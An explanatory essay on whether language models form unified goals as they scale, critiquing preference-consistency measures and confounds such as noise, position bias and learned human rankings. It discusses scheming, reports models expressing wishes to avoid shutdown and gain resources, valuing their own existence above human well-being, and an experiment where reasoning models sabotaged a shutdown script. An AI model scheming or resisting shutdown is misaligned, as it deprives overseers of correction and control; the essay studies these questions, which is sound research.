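# Capability growth, narrowed outputs and the appearance of unified goals in language models

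## What it would mean for goals to unify as models grow

Researchers have begun to ask whether large language models, the text-predicting neural networks behind chat assistants and coding agents, have anything like goals. One method is to give a model pairs of outcomes (one outcome is "You receive a pet parrot"), ask which it would choose, repeat this many times, and measure how well the answers fit a single ranking. Using this method, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Utility Engineering* that larger models choose more consistently, which they took as evidence that value systems emerge with scale. There are exceptions. In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), the small model GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3% for coherence, while the larger GPT-5.4 scored only 58.6%. Where consistency does rise, the formation of a goal is only one of several quite different processes that could explain it.

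### Training stages and scaling studies

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, they run a very large body of text through the network and adjust its weights, the numbers inside it, so that it gives a higher probability to the word that comes next. After each batch of text, a program uses a method called gradient descent to compute which small change to each weight would have improved the prediction, and makes that change. The result is a base model, which may continue a question with an answer or with three more questions, since both occur in ordinary text.

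Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example answers, and it learns to respond like an assistant. In preference optimization, human or automated raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the answer the raters preferred more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model makes complete attempts at a task, a scoring rule grades them, and training raises the probability of the steps that led to high scores. Developers use reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

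If any of these stages gives a model a goal, reinforcement learning is the one people usually suspect. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model before reinforcement learning as a dynamical system, something that moves from one state to the next, and holds that it becomes an optimizer only if developers train it to act as one.

A scaling study measures one property across models of different sizes in the same family, or across checkpoints, the copies of a single model that its developers saved during training. Hägele and colleagues compared sizes within the Qwen3 family, up to 32 billion weights, and call size an imperfect proxy for intelligence. Both approaches change several things at once. Larger models in a family know more and follow instructions better, and developers may have trained the small ones to imitate the large ones. Later checkpoints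 have had more training than earlier ones, and often a different kind.

### One goal or many habits

Goal unification means that a model forms one objective that governs its behavior across many different situations. A model that hasn't done this has a collection of separate habits, such as apologizing when users complain, picking the cautious option in medical questions and trying to make failing software tests pass. Each habit comes from some part of the training data and switches on in its own kind of situation. If the model's goals unify, all of these behaviors follow from a single aim together with its world model, meaning what it has learned about how things are and what follows from what.

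How likely goals are to unify as models grow depends partly on what a goal is. The disagreement is clearest in a dispute about scheming, which means performing well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives a 25% probability of scheming if developers use baseline machine-learning methods to train goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to scheme. One consideration in favor of expecting scheming was a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* roughly defines this type of argument as reasoning that, because a space holds many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. In this case, a very wide range of goals would motivate scheming, while only fairly specific goals would make a model perform well without it.

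Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn. They gave the example of a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. Among all the functions that fit those examples, the share that gets even half of the remaining sums right is too small for standard software to compute, yet trained networks add correctly. Carlsmith relied on a looser version of the count, which Belrose and Pope rejected on the same grounds.

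They then asked what would have to be true for the counting argument to work for goals even though it fails for addition. They answered that goals would have to be distinct things inside a system that explain its behavior, a view they called goal realism. Carlsmith had described a picture of this kind, in which a model has a "goal slot" and a separate engine for achieving goals, so changing the contents of the slot redirects the whole engine. The essay defends the opposing view, goal reductionism, which holds that goal-talk is "just a way of categorizing certain patterns of behavior". On this view, training produces many heuristics that particular contexts activate, and people may or may not find it convenient to sum them up as a goal. Belrose later called this part of the essay "an argument in the alternative", since the case against counting did not depend on it, but it is the part that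 matters for deciding what a consistency score measures.

Two of Belrose and Pope's arguments bear directly on language models. The first is that a network with a fully separate goal slot would have to carry information that is useless for its present goal in case another goal needed it, and that networks trained as a whole for a task usually do better than ones built from reusable modules. The second is a thought experiment about a hospital planner that gets many operation plans from a language model, uses a classifier to estimate the odds that each leads to a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest odds. The planner has an explicit inner objective, yet Belrose and Pope expect that more search would produce plans that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than a cunning campaign against lawsuits.

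Critics found gaps in both the arguments and the definition. Evolution also shaped animals as wholes, yet animals came out highly modular. A reductionist can reduce a goal to a mechanism inside the network just as well as to behavior. The view also fits people poorly. Someone buys a ticket to New York because she wants to be there, and her representation of that aim helps explain the purchase. Belrose and Pope defend the choice of behavior by arguing that an agent's goal cannot change unless its behavior changes in at least one possible situation. That seems right, but it shows only that goals and behavior vary together, not which explains the other.

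In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, a section of the report, Carlsmith places the slot-and-engine design at one end of a spectrum and a tangle of local heuristics at the other, with people somewhere between. A person can plan for a task she has never seen, but she can also reach for a cookie without having decided to. He argues that varied tasks favor explicit reasoning about means and ends, while speed in a narrow range of tasks favors rules of thumb. A bond trader's instincts may beat careful reasoning about bonds but fail in crypto. On that argument, scale could well give models a better general reasoning engine. But such an engine is a capability that can serve whatever aim the prompt supplies, so a model could have a very good one without any unified goal of its own.

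The two distinctions do not match exactly. A goal realist may think that a particular model holds five goals, or none. A reductionist can accept that a larger model's habits fit a shorter description than a smaller model's did, but denies that some further thing inside the model produces the fit.

### What each view predicts

Suppose a large model consistently favors cheap options over quick ones when it books travel, orders computing time and gives advice on home repairs. Developers then fine-tune it only on travel questions until it picks the fast train. If a single goal of saving money produced all three patterns and the training changed that goal, the model should now also order the faster servers and recommend the plumber who can come today. If the patterns are three separate dispositions, its answers about servers and plumbers should stay roughly the same, and developers should be able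 to change each disposition without changing the others.

Real results would be harder to interpret. Fine-tuning might add an exception for travel without changing the objective, so a unified model would look fragmented. Separate habits may also share parts of the network, so that changing one also affects questions that resemble travel. Some spread is therefore compatible with both unified goals and separate habits, but its pattern is more informative. A changed objective should affect choices between money and time even when they look nothing like travel bookings, whereas the effect of overlap between habits should depend on how closely the questions resemble travel bookings on the surface.

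*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) makes a further prediction by treating goals as representations that an agent can combine. In its example, a rat has two goals, each of which is to collect a different small piece of cheese on the way to a large one. Averaging the behaviors that suit the separate goals may send the rat straight to the large piece. A rat with the combined goal collects both small pieces first. A system that works from goals should handle the combination sensibly, even when neither of the routes it used for the separate goals works.

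An objective that governs many situations should also stay the same when the format changes and over a long conversation. The evidence on format is mixed. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reports that models show structured priorities when values conflict, but that these priorities depend on how researchers elicit them. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) cites findings that the personas of current models drift over long dialogues and agentic sessions. Both findings are evidence against complete unification in current models, although a persona could drift while an underlying objective stayed fixed.

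### Why consistent choices cannot settle it

A man in a foreign city might order the lentil soup at the same café every day for a month. He may like it better than anything else there, or he may much prefer the fish but order the soup because it is the only item on the menu he can read. His orders would be perfectly consistent in either case, so another month of lunches would not show which explanation is right, but a translated menu might.

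Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function *R* gives every action in every situation a value between −1 and 1. The planner *p*, competent or not, turns a reward function into a policy π, which specifies what the agent does in each situation. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the policy if *p*(*R*) = π. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that makes the pair compatible with the policy. The proof is simply to choose the planner that ignores its reward function and always returns π.

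An obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates a description of the pair. Every compatible pair contains enough information to compute π, so none can be much simpler than π itself. Three absurd pairs come close to that floor, because a few extra lines of code build each of them from π:

- a reward of zero everywhere, with the planner that always returns π (the man wants nothing and has a soup habit);
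- a reward of 1 for whatever the agent in fact does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward (he wants exactly what he gets);
- the same reward with its sign reversed, and a planner that seeks the lowest reward (he hates soup and unfailingly picks what he hates).

Sign reversal also works on sensible pairs of planner and reward. If −*p* is the planner that does with −*R* what *p* does with *R*, then (−*p*, −*R*) yields the same behavior as (*p*, *R*) and is about as simple, but it implies exactly opposite goals.

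These results assume the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, which is far more than a preference test reveals. However, program length depends on the programming language, so the claims hold only for "reasonable" languages, and the claim that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture with qualitative support. The paper is about people, but the formalism needs only a policy, so it also applies to a language model. The paper allows that observers can narrow the possibilities by making assumptions about the reward or the planner, which observation alone cannot supply. Most observers would dismiss the soup-hater, but common sense does not rule out the man who wants fish and cannot read, so somebody has to test his reading.

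Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, find the same difficulty in tests of AI systems. One published definition counts a system as goal-directed to the extent that assuming it optimizes some utility function predicts its behavior well. A mouse that heads steadily for the cheese scores high. But when a second mouse sees the first one turn away, it cannot tell whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a method that measures an agent's abilities in controlled settings, works out the best behavior open to an agent with those abilities, and then measures how close the agent comes to it. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure, which is a stronger claim than the café case requires, since measuring ability separately would already resolve much of the difficulty there.

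Carlsmith suggests that ability and motive may not be separable. He compares two equally strong and intelligent workers on a factory farm, one an animal-rights advocate who wants the wages for charity and the other a man who enjoys the tasks. The advocate will probably do the job worse because his compassion slows him down. In such a messy system, the observer partly decides where the planner ends and the reward begins.

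Even perfect competence does not determine what a system's goal is. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is after flies or small black dots, given that nearly all the dots around it are flies. Belrose and Pope see this puzzle as a reason to doubt that frogs have goals with precise contents, but a realist can respond by looking at cases where the dots are not flies. Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained a game-playing system on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand edge, and it learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Placing the coin randomly in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to correct this.

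### Three confounds, and the cost of a wrong reading

A confound is a process other than goal unification that changes with scale or training and affects the same score. Better knowledge and comprehension can raise consistency, because a model that understands the options contradicts itself less often by mistake. Post-training can raise it by concentrating probability on fewer outputs, so that repeated answers agree. Narrow training or test data can raise it by making a local habit look like a general preference. Unification could still happen alongside all three. Post-training is especially hard to separate from unification, because reinforcement learning narrows outputs and is also the stage most likely to turn a model into an optimizer.

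Carlsmith gives scheming a conditional probability of 25%, while Belrose and Pope put the chance that it emerges spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. The two figures answer somewhat different questions, but much of the gap arises because Carlsmith attributes goals to trained networks more readily than Belrose and Pope do. Carlsmith thinks scheming may need cleaner goal-directedness than ordinary helpfulness does. A schemer behaves well because it has calculated that doing so serves its power, and it must be ready to stop when the calculation changes. Evidence that goals unify with scale would make such a model more plausible.

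If a confound produced the evidence for unified goals, people will raise their estimate of the risk from hidden long-term plans without good reason, and direct safety work there when scattered failures are more likely. Hägele and colleagues distinguish consistent pursuit of a wrong objective from erratic failure, which they liken to industrial accidents. In the Qwen3 family, they found that larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. They measured errors against correct answers, not consistency among preferences. Wrongly believing that a model has one objective can also make developers overconfident. If they think they have corrected that objective on travel questions, they may not check what the model does with servers.

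The opposite mistake is to attribute a real change in goals to better reading comprehension or narrower outputs. A scheming model performs well in training by definition, so ordinary performance tests would not reveal it, and increasingly unified choices across unrelated situations might be one of the few early signs. Low consistency is weak reassurance, because messy goal-directedness is quite compatible with power-seeking, as Carlsmith points out using the example of humans.

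## How preference consistency is scored and why it rises with model size

Early studies of goals and scale simply asked models what they wanted. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) used language models to write 154 sets of test questions, then gave them to models of different sizes and with different amounts of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of post-training that scores answers using people's ratings. Larger models more often expressed a desire to gain resources and preserve their goals, and models with more RLHF more often expressed a desire to avoid shutdown. Larger models were also more inclined to repeat a user's views back, which is a reason for caution because a model that predicts text well may give whatever answer a question seems to invite. A model's answer about shutdown also reveals little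 about whether it is related to the same model's answers on money or medicine.

Mazeika and colleagues looked for that connection in *Utility Engineering*, which was released in February 2025 and later appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They assembled 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". They showed a model two of these at a time, asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. For most experiments they asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1.0, so that answers were sampled with the probabilities the model assigns them. They then asked again with the two options swapped and pooled the results.

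Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about. The program starts with a random set of pairs, fits a provisional ranking, and then moves on to pairs that are close together in that ranking and outcomes that have had few comparisons. As a result, each model gets a somewhat different set of questions, weighted toward pairs it ranks close together.

The main comparison covers 18 open and 5 proprietary models, ranging from half a billion to 405 billion weights. It measures capability by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects. All of them are chat models, so post-training had already shaped them, in different ways.

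### Three scores

The simplest score is confidence. If a model picks a kayak over a horse in 18 of 20 answers, its confidence on that pair is 90%. Average confidence across many pairs rises with MMLU accuracy. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a sign of growing completeness, which means having a view on how any two outcomes compare. They also warn that decisiveness alone might reflect "merely random arrangements". Someone who flipped a coin once for each pair and always stuck to the result would have 100% confidence, even though the preferences were arbitrary.

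The second score, the rate of cycles, would show that he is choosing at random. A cycle is a set of choices such as preferring the kayak to the horse, the horse to the parrot and the parrot to the kayak. Three pairs with two possible answers each make eight patterns, and two of these are cycles, so coin flips produce cycles in 25% of triples, whether he writes the results down or flips again each time. Mazeika and colleagues sampled triples from each model's choices and found that the cycle rate fell sharply as capability rose, to below 1% in the largest models.

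Preference cycles can become rarer as a model grows more confident, even if its ranking stays the same. Suppose a model has a fixed ranking of three outcomes and picks the higher-ranked one in any pair with probability *p*, and we draw one answer per pair. A cycle appears if the two neighboring pairs come out right and the outer pair wrong, with probability *p*²(1 − *p*), or if the neighboring pairs come out wrong and the outer pair right, with probability (1 − *p*)²*p*. The total is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 25% when *p* is 0.5, 9% when it is 0.9, and just under 1% when it is 0.99. A drop from 9% to 1% might therefore mean that a model has resolved conflicts among its preferences, or that it makes fewer slips in reporting a ranking it already had.

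The third score tests whether one ranking can explain all the choices together. It uses a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, in which the utility of an outcome varies from one moment to the next. Each outcome *x* has a bell curve of possible utilities with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*). A comparison draws one utility for each outcome and picks the higher. If the draws are independent, the difference between them also follows a bell curve, whose mean is the difference of the two means and whose variance is the sum of the two variances. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is therefore

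P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If the two means are equal, the probability is 50%, and it moves toward 100% as the gap between the means grows relative to the spread.

A program searches for the values of μ and σ that best match the observed choices. The researchers then check how often the fitted model correctly predicts the choice in pairs the program did not see. This accuracy rose steadily with scale, and it is the main evidence for the claim that value systems emerge. High accuracy does rule out answers like those of the man with his written coin flips. His answers on one set of pairs carry no information about the others, so a fitted utility function would predict the unseen pairs no better than chance.

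### Stronger preferences or less noise

Multiplying every μ and every σ by ten makes the top and bottom of the fraction in the formula ten times larger, so the predicted probability for every pair stays the same. We can therefore tell from the data that some outcomes have noisier utilities than others within one model, but we cannot determine the overall level of noise.

Suppose a small model's mean is 1 higher for a kayak than for a horse, and both σs are 1. The formula gives a 76% chance of choosing the kayak. A larger model chooses the kayak 98% of the time. The formula gives that result if the gap between the means triples and the σs stay the same, or if the gap stays the same and both σs fall to a third. In the first case, the larger model's preference for the kayak over the horse is three times as strong. In the second, its preference is no stronger than the small model's, but it chooses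 more reliably, perhaps because it misreads the options less often. Both descriptions predict the same answers, so asking the same questions a thousand more times wouldn't show which is right.

Researchers usually set the noise level, σ, by convention. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a fit to 12,500 comparisons among 500 concepts in which σ equals 1 for every item. This is a reasonable way to fix the units, but any fall in noise then appears as wider gaps between the means, which look like stronger preferences.

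The same ambiguity follows from how language models produce text. A model gives each possible next word or word fragment a score, called a logit, then divides the scores by the temperature and converts them into probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that sampling from these probabilities is equivalent to adding random noise, scaled by the temperature, to each logit and picking the highest total. Halving the temperature therefore has the same effect on choices as doubling every logit. Mazeika and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 in most of their experiments, but this does not make different models directly comparable, because training determines how far apart each model's logits are.

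In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the fitted means at different temperatures correlated above 0.99. This shows that the order and relative spacing of the outcomes were stable, but it gives little information about the strength of the preferences, because a correlation ignores any common multiplier.

### An alphabetical chooser

By these measures, a program that always picks the alphabetically first option is more coherent than any language model. It picks the asteroid over the fall in global poverty, and $10 over $500,000. But it always gives the same answer to the same pair, and its choices never form a cycle. If the alphabetically first outcome is assigned a utility of 500, the next 499 and so on, with a tiny σ, the Thurstonian formula reproduces the program's choices on all 124,750 pairs.

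The expected scores of three artificial choosers, given plenty of answers per pair, are as follows.

| Chooser | Confidence | Cycles | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin for every answer | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Flips once per pair and keeps the result | 100% | 25% | 50% |
| Takes the alphabetically earlier option | 100% | 0% | up to 100% |

In practice, the first figure in the table would be higher. With twenty answers per pair, a coin-flipper gives its more frequent answer about 59% of the time on average, by chance.

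The robustness checks in *Utility Engineering* are good evidence that GPT-4o does not choose alphabetically. Mazeika and colleagues repeated the questions in seven languages, with altered punctuation and typing errors, in different phrasings, with different labels for the options, and after long stretches of unrelated software code. The rankings from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated. A program that chose alphabetically would keep the same ranking with new labels or after the software code, since the text of the outcomes does not change, but translation would scramble its ranking.

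Translation cannot reveal a simple rule that depends on meaning. A program that picked whichever event most people would call better news would rank outcomes in much the same way in Arabic as in English. It would prefer the fall in poverty to the asteroid, and its consistency would improve as it got better at judging what people consider good news. The three scores don't show whether such a program has values or merely knows about other people's.

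### The dispute over answer order

Soon after the paper came out, readers who tried some of the questions on GPT-4o-mini reported that it often chose "A" whichever outcome was in that position. They suspected that many of the answers depended on position and that the models' preferences were weak at best.

Mazeika and colleagues replied in an appendix that order effects are a way of expressing indifference. The question allows only two answers, so a model with no preference must still pick one, and always answering "A" is one way to do that. For example, GPT-4o answers "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It chooses the money in both orders when the sum rises to $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum falls to $1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to use "B" for the same purpose. Pooling the two orders turns "always A" into an even split, which correctly records indifference,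 and doing so made the utility models predict unseen choices considerably better across a wide range of language models. They also found that order effects become rare as models grow.

The reply shows that a model can have an order effect and still have preferences, but it doesn't establish that the order effect means indifference. Suppose GPT-4o has a fixed bias toward the first position, equivalent to adding a constant *b* to the utility of whatever appears there. It would then pick "A" in both orders when the utility gap between the outcomes is smaller than *b*, and the better outcome in both orders when the gap is larger, which is the pattern with the car. Pooling the two orders would also improve the fit on this account, because the bias favors a different outcome in each order and mostly cancels out.

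Results from other models fit both accounts. Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose among investment portfolios and found that moving an option to a different position could change the value a model attached to it. This changed the choice itself mainly when the model was close to indifferent. For open models, they read the logits, which suggests a way to separate the two accounts. The probability of "A" should be a little higher with the car first than with the money first if GPT-4o slightly prefers the car and a bias hides it, and the same in both orders if it is indifferent. The pooled choices of "A" or "B" are too coarse to show this difference when the model gives the same answer almost every time.

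Either way, the habit affects the scaling trend. A small model that always answers "A" on 30% of pairs and is perfectly decisive on the rest would have an average confidence of 85% after pooling. A larger model with the same underlying ranking that does this on only 5% of pairs would score 97.5%. If the habit reflects indifference, the larger model has formed more preferences. If it is a bias, the larger model is only less affected by the letters. The capability axis has a related problem, because MMLU answers are also letters. A model that favors one letter regardless of content would score lower on both MMLU and the preference test, which would strengthen the correlation between them.

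### Tests that go beyond ranking

Mazeika and colleagues also ran tests that are harder for a trivial chooser to pass than fitting a ranking. In one, they offered lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. An agent that maximizes expected utility should value a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. More capable models came closer to this average. The trend was similar when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For instance, the value it placed on a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election roughly matched the average value it placed on the individual candidates, weighted by the chances it gave them. Across models, the correlation between MMLU accuracy and the size of the mismatch was about −0.68.

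Another test used 20 small scenarios in which one of two starting states makes a good ending more likely. As models grew larger, their utilities fit better with valuing the starting states as means to the endings. The effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with absurd ones, so that working hard made a promotion less likely. They interpret the results as evidence that models value some outcomes as means to an end. The results also depend heavily on what the model knows about jobs and promotions. Better knowledge alone could improve a larger model's results on the scenarios and the election question, even if it cared about the same things as a smaller one.

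They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This extends the consistency beyond choices between "A" and "B", though the questions are still hypothetical.

Linear probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's internal activations, could predict the utilities, and did so more accurately in larger models. This shows that the network contains the information, but not that it uses the information when choosing. The utilities of different models also became more alike with scale. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this is because the models were pretrained on overlapping data. If they are right, models learn much of the ranking from text, and we would expect their rankings to converge as they get better at learning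 the same thing.

### Newer models and real tasks

The 2025 results covered models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) repeated the scaling comparison with 20 models from ten providers. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the most capable models. In this study, the models had to perform the tasks they chose. One experiment offered pairs of questions, most of them from Quora, and the model answered the one it picked. Another offered pairs of professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of economically valuable work, and the model began the one it picked. The study measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index because many of these models score close to the maximum on MMLU.

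The trend held on the Quora questions, where capability correlated at −0.67 with the cycle rate and at 0.51 with the strength of preferences. On GDPval tasks, capability correlated with strength at 0.55. Wang and colleagues calculated strength from a Bradley-Terry model that removes the effect of position, so a fading habit of picking "A" cannot directly explain the two correlations with strength. But the model fixes the level of noise, so, like the Thurstonian fit, it cannot distinguish a stronger preference from a less noisy one.

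The cycle result is more vulnerable to position bias, because cycles were counted in the raw choices and a model with a strong position bias tends to produce more of them. Leaving out models whose bias amounted to choosing one position at least 76% of the time between equally good options weakened the Quora correlation only to −0.60 among 14 models. The GDPval correlation fell to −0.25 among 13 models, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.42). Some weakening was likely in any case, since dropping models removes data and may narrow the range of capability. Even so, weak models with strong position biases may account for much of the GDPval trend.

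Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because they consider choices that change with position incoherent, whatever the cause. That view is sensible for anyone who relies on the choices. A company that delegates purchasing to a model will lose money to a clever supplier whether the inconsistency comes from confused values or from a bias toward the first item on the list. But the cause matters to the question of whether goals unify. When a model stops favoring the first position, we learn nothing about whether its remaining preferences come from a single objective.

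The 20 models differ in their use of reasoning as well as in capability. Nine always reason before answering, two do so adaptively, and nine ran without reasoning. The six least capable models on the index all ran without it, while the six most capable all used it in some form. The correlation with capability therefore partly reflects differences between reasoning models and others, and reasoning models usually go through much more reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues had no access to base models, so they could not establish which preferences existed before post-training.

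Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the Thurstonian fit on seven recent models, using separate lists of outcomes about religions, animal species, countries and political policies. Fitted utilities predicted unseen choices with 94.4% accuracy on average, and never below 88.9%. They did not compare accuracy with capability, but the averages differed little between models. Qwen3.5 9B, with about nine billion weights, averaged 93.6%, slightly above the far larger DeepSeek V3.2 at 93.4%. The best model, Qwen3.6 Plus, reached 95.6%. On lists like these, a utility function describes a small recent model about as well as a large one, so the score has little room to rise with size. Tests that alter the outcomes slightly, like those in *Incoherent Values?*, leave more room for models to differ.

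## How growing capability raises consistency

To choose reliably between a kayak and a fall in global poverty, a model has to understand both descriptions, have some basis for ranking them, and answer in the requested form. Models tend to get better at all three as they grow. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the rising consistency scores as the emergence of values, but improvement in any of these skills can raise the scores without any change in a model's goals.

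### Misreading fewer of the options

Suppose a language model's average utilities for a kayak, a horse and a house are 0, 1 and 2. It makes some random error in each comparison, perhaps because it skips a word or misjudges how much an offer is worth. The Thurstonian model represents this error as σ, the spread of an outcome's utility around its average. If larger models read more carefully, σ might fall from 2 to 1 to 0.5 while the three averages stay fixed.

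If every outcome has the same σ, the chance of picking the better of two options is Φ(gap / (σ√2)). At σ = 2, this is *p* = Φ(0.354) = 63.8% for neighbors in the ranking, which are 1 apart, and *q* = Φ(0.707) = 76.0% for the kayak and the house, which are 2 apart. A cycle can arise in two ways. If errors in different comparisons are independent, the model gets both neighboring pairs right but picks the kayak over the house with probability *p*²(1 − *q*) = 9.76%, and gets both neighboring pairs wrong but picks the house over the kayak with probability (1 − *p*)²*q* = 9.95%. The total is 19.7%. The same steps with a smaller σ give the other rows.

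| σ | Chance of picking the better of two neighbors | Chance of picking the house over the kayak | Average confidence | Cycle rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63.8% | 76.0% | 67.9% | 19.7% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 92.1% | 81.4% | 9.8% |
| 0.5 | 92.1% | 99.8% | 94.7% | 0.8% |

Confidence rises from row to row, and the cycle rate ends below 1%, as it did for the largest models in the study by Mazeika and colleagues. Accuracy on unseen pairs would also rise, because there would be fewer random slips, which even a perfect ranking cannot predict. Yet no preference has changed, and the difference in value between the house and the kayak is the same in the last row as in the first.

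A model can also reduce its error by averaging several independent impressions. The average of 16 has a quarter of the spread of a single one, so it would take σ from 2 to 0.5 and the cycle rate from 19.7% to 0.8%. Hägele and colleagues tested averaging on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They collected 320 answers to each question from OpenAI's o4-mini and averaged the answer probabilities in groups of up to 32. The variance between groups shrank in inverse proportion to group size. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, so any goals it had did too. Reasoning models may do something similar within a single answer when they check their work.

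Some of the variation in models' answers comes from the question. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, identify ambiguity and indifference as causes that researchers often overlook. They cite an experiment in which reasoning models had to solve a series of problems and also allow a script to shut them down. The models often sabotaged the script, which looked like self-preservation. Most of the resistance disappeared when other researchers rewrote the prompt to make clear that the shutdown took priority, so different samples had probably interpreted an unclear instruction differently. For indifference, Graham and colleagues cite a study that asked GPT-4o to compare the lives of people from different countries and gave it a neutral option, which it chose every time.

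To exclude both causes, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions with one obvious reading and either high stakes or a clear answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They sampled 20 answers per question, and another model sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. Sixteen chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. The test is deliberately lenient, so a low score does not prove that a model is coherent, but it suggests that some of the inconsistency in other studies came from the questions.

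### Learning the order that human text implies

Human writing contains a rough ranking of events. Hardly anyone describes an asteroid impact as good news, and people write about gaining a house as better than gaining a kayak. A small model may recognize these words without having learned how much each event matters, so it ranks the events close together and its choices between them are nearly random. As it learns more, the gaps in its ranking widen to match those in the text.

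The cycle rate depends only on the size of the gaps relative to σ, so wider gaps lower it just as smaller errors do. When the gaps widen, something in the model has changed, but the change could be in its knowledge of what people value.

Learning from similar text should also make different models agree. Suppose each model's ranking is a shared human ranking plus stable errors of its own. If the shared part has a variance of 1 and each model's errors have a variance of *v*, two models' utilities will correlate at 1/(1 + *v*). That is 0.5 when *v* is 1, 0.8 when it is 0.25 and 0.96 when it is 0.04. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities converge as models grow. Hägele and colleagues cite findings that larger models have more similar internal representations across architectures and make more correlated errors, even when different companies built them. If two models make the same mistake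 about chemistry, the most likely reason is that they learned from overlapping data, not that they share a goal.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that the structure they found is more than parroting. They say earlier work treated models' opinions as isolated answers, whereas a consistent ranking of hundreds of outcomes is evidence of a value system. This is a good argument against the idea that models memorize unrelated opinions, but a weaker one against the idea that they learned the ranking as a whole. For example, someone who has read ten thousand restaurant reviews could rank a city's restaurants with no cycles even if they had never eaten at any of them.

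However, learning from text may not explain everything in the rankings. Mazeika and colleagues also report models that value their own existence above human well-being, a ranking most people would not give if asked. Text could still be the source, since science fiction contains plenty of machines with such priorities, but then the model has learned to answer as a certain kind of character rather than to report a consensus. Values learned from text can still be values, just as people pick up most of theirs from others. Goal unification depends on whether the learned ranking governs what the model does, and better knowledge of the ranking would raise the consistency scores whether or not it does.

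### Following the question

A preference question is also an instruction to compare two options and reply with a single letter. A model that follows instructions poorly may explain both options, or pick a letter without connecting it to the content. A model that follows them well can treat the question as an assignment and answer as something with settled preferences would, just as it would write a letter of complaint on a customer's behalf.

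A model that gets better at formatting its answers can also score as more consistent, depending on how the test treats failed answers. When Hägele and colleagues could not extract an answer from a model's output, they recorded an even split over all the options. This happened only with two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3, and not with Alibaba's Qwen3. In a preference test, an even split looks like indifference, so this rule would make a model that learned to write its answer properly appear to have formed preferences. The worked examples in the GPQA prompt contained no reasoning, and Llama 3 and Gemma 3 tended to copy their style and performed worse as a result. Hägele and colleagues had to remove the examples to compare the families.

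Size and post-training also interact. In the Qwen3 family, accuracy rose with size for base models, instruction-tuned models, and models that reason before they answer, but it rose noticeably faster for the reasoning models. Hägele and colleagues interpret this as a multiplicative effect, in which reinforcement learning improves larger models more. The trend across sizes in a family of reasoning models therefore reflects both size and how much training added at each size.

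### The argument that smarter agents are less coherent

Capability may not raise consistency in every sense. In a 2023 essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher then at Google, argued that more intelligent agents are less coherent. Many accounts of the danger from AI assume instead that a superintelligent system would pursue one goal single-mindedly. He observed that people are apparently the cleverest creatures on Earth, yet they sabotage themselves and change their aims. He added that a complex system should be harder to hold to a single purpose than a simple one.

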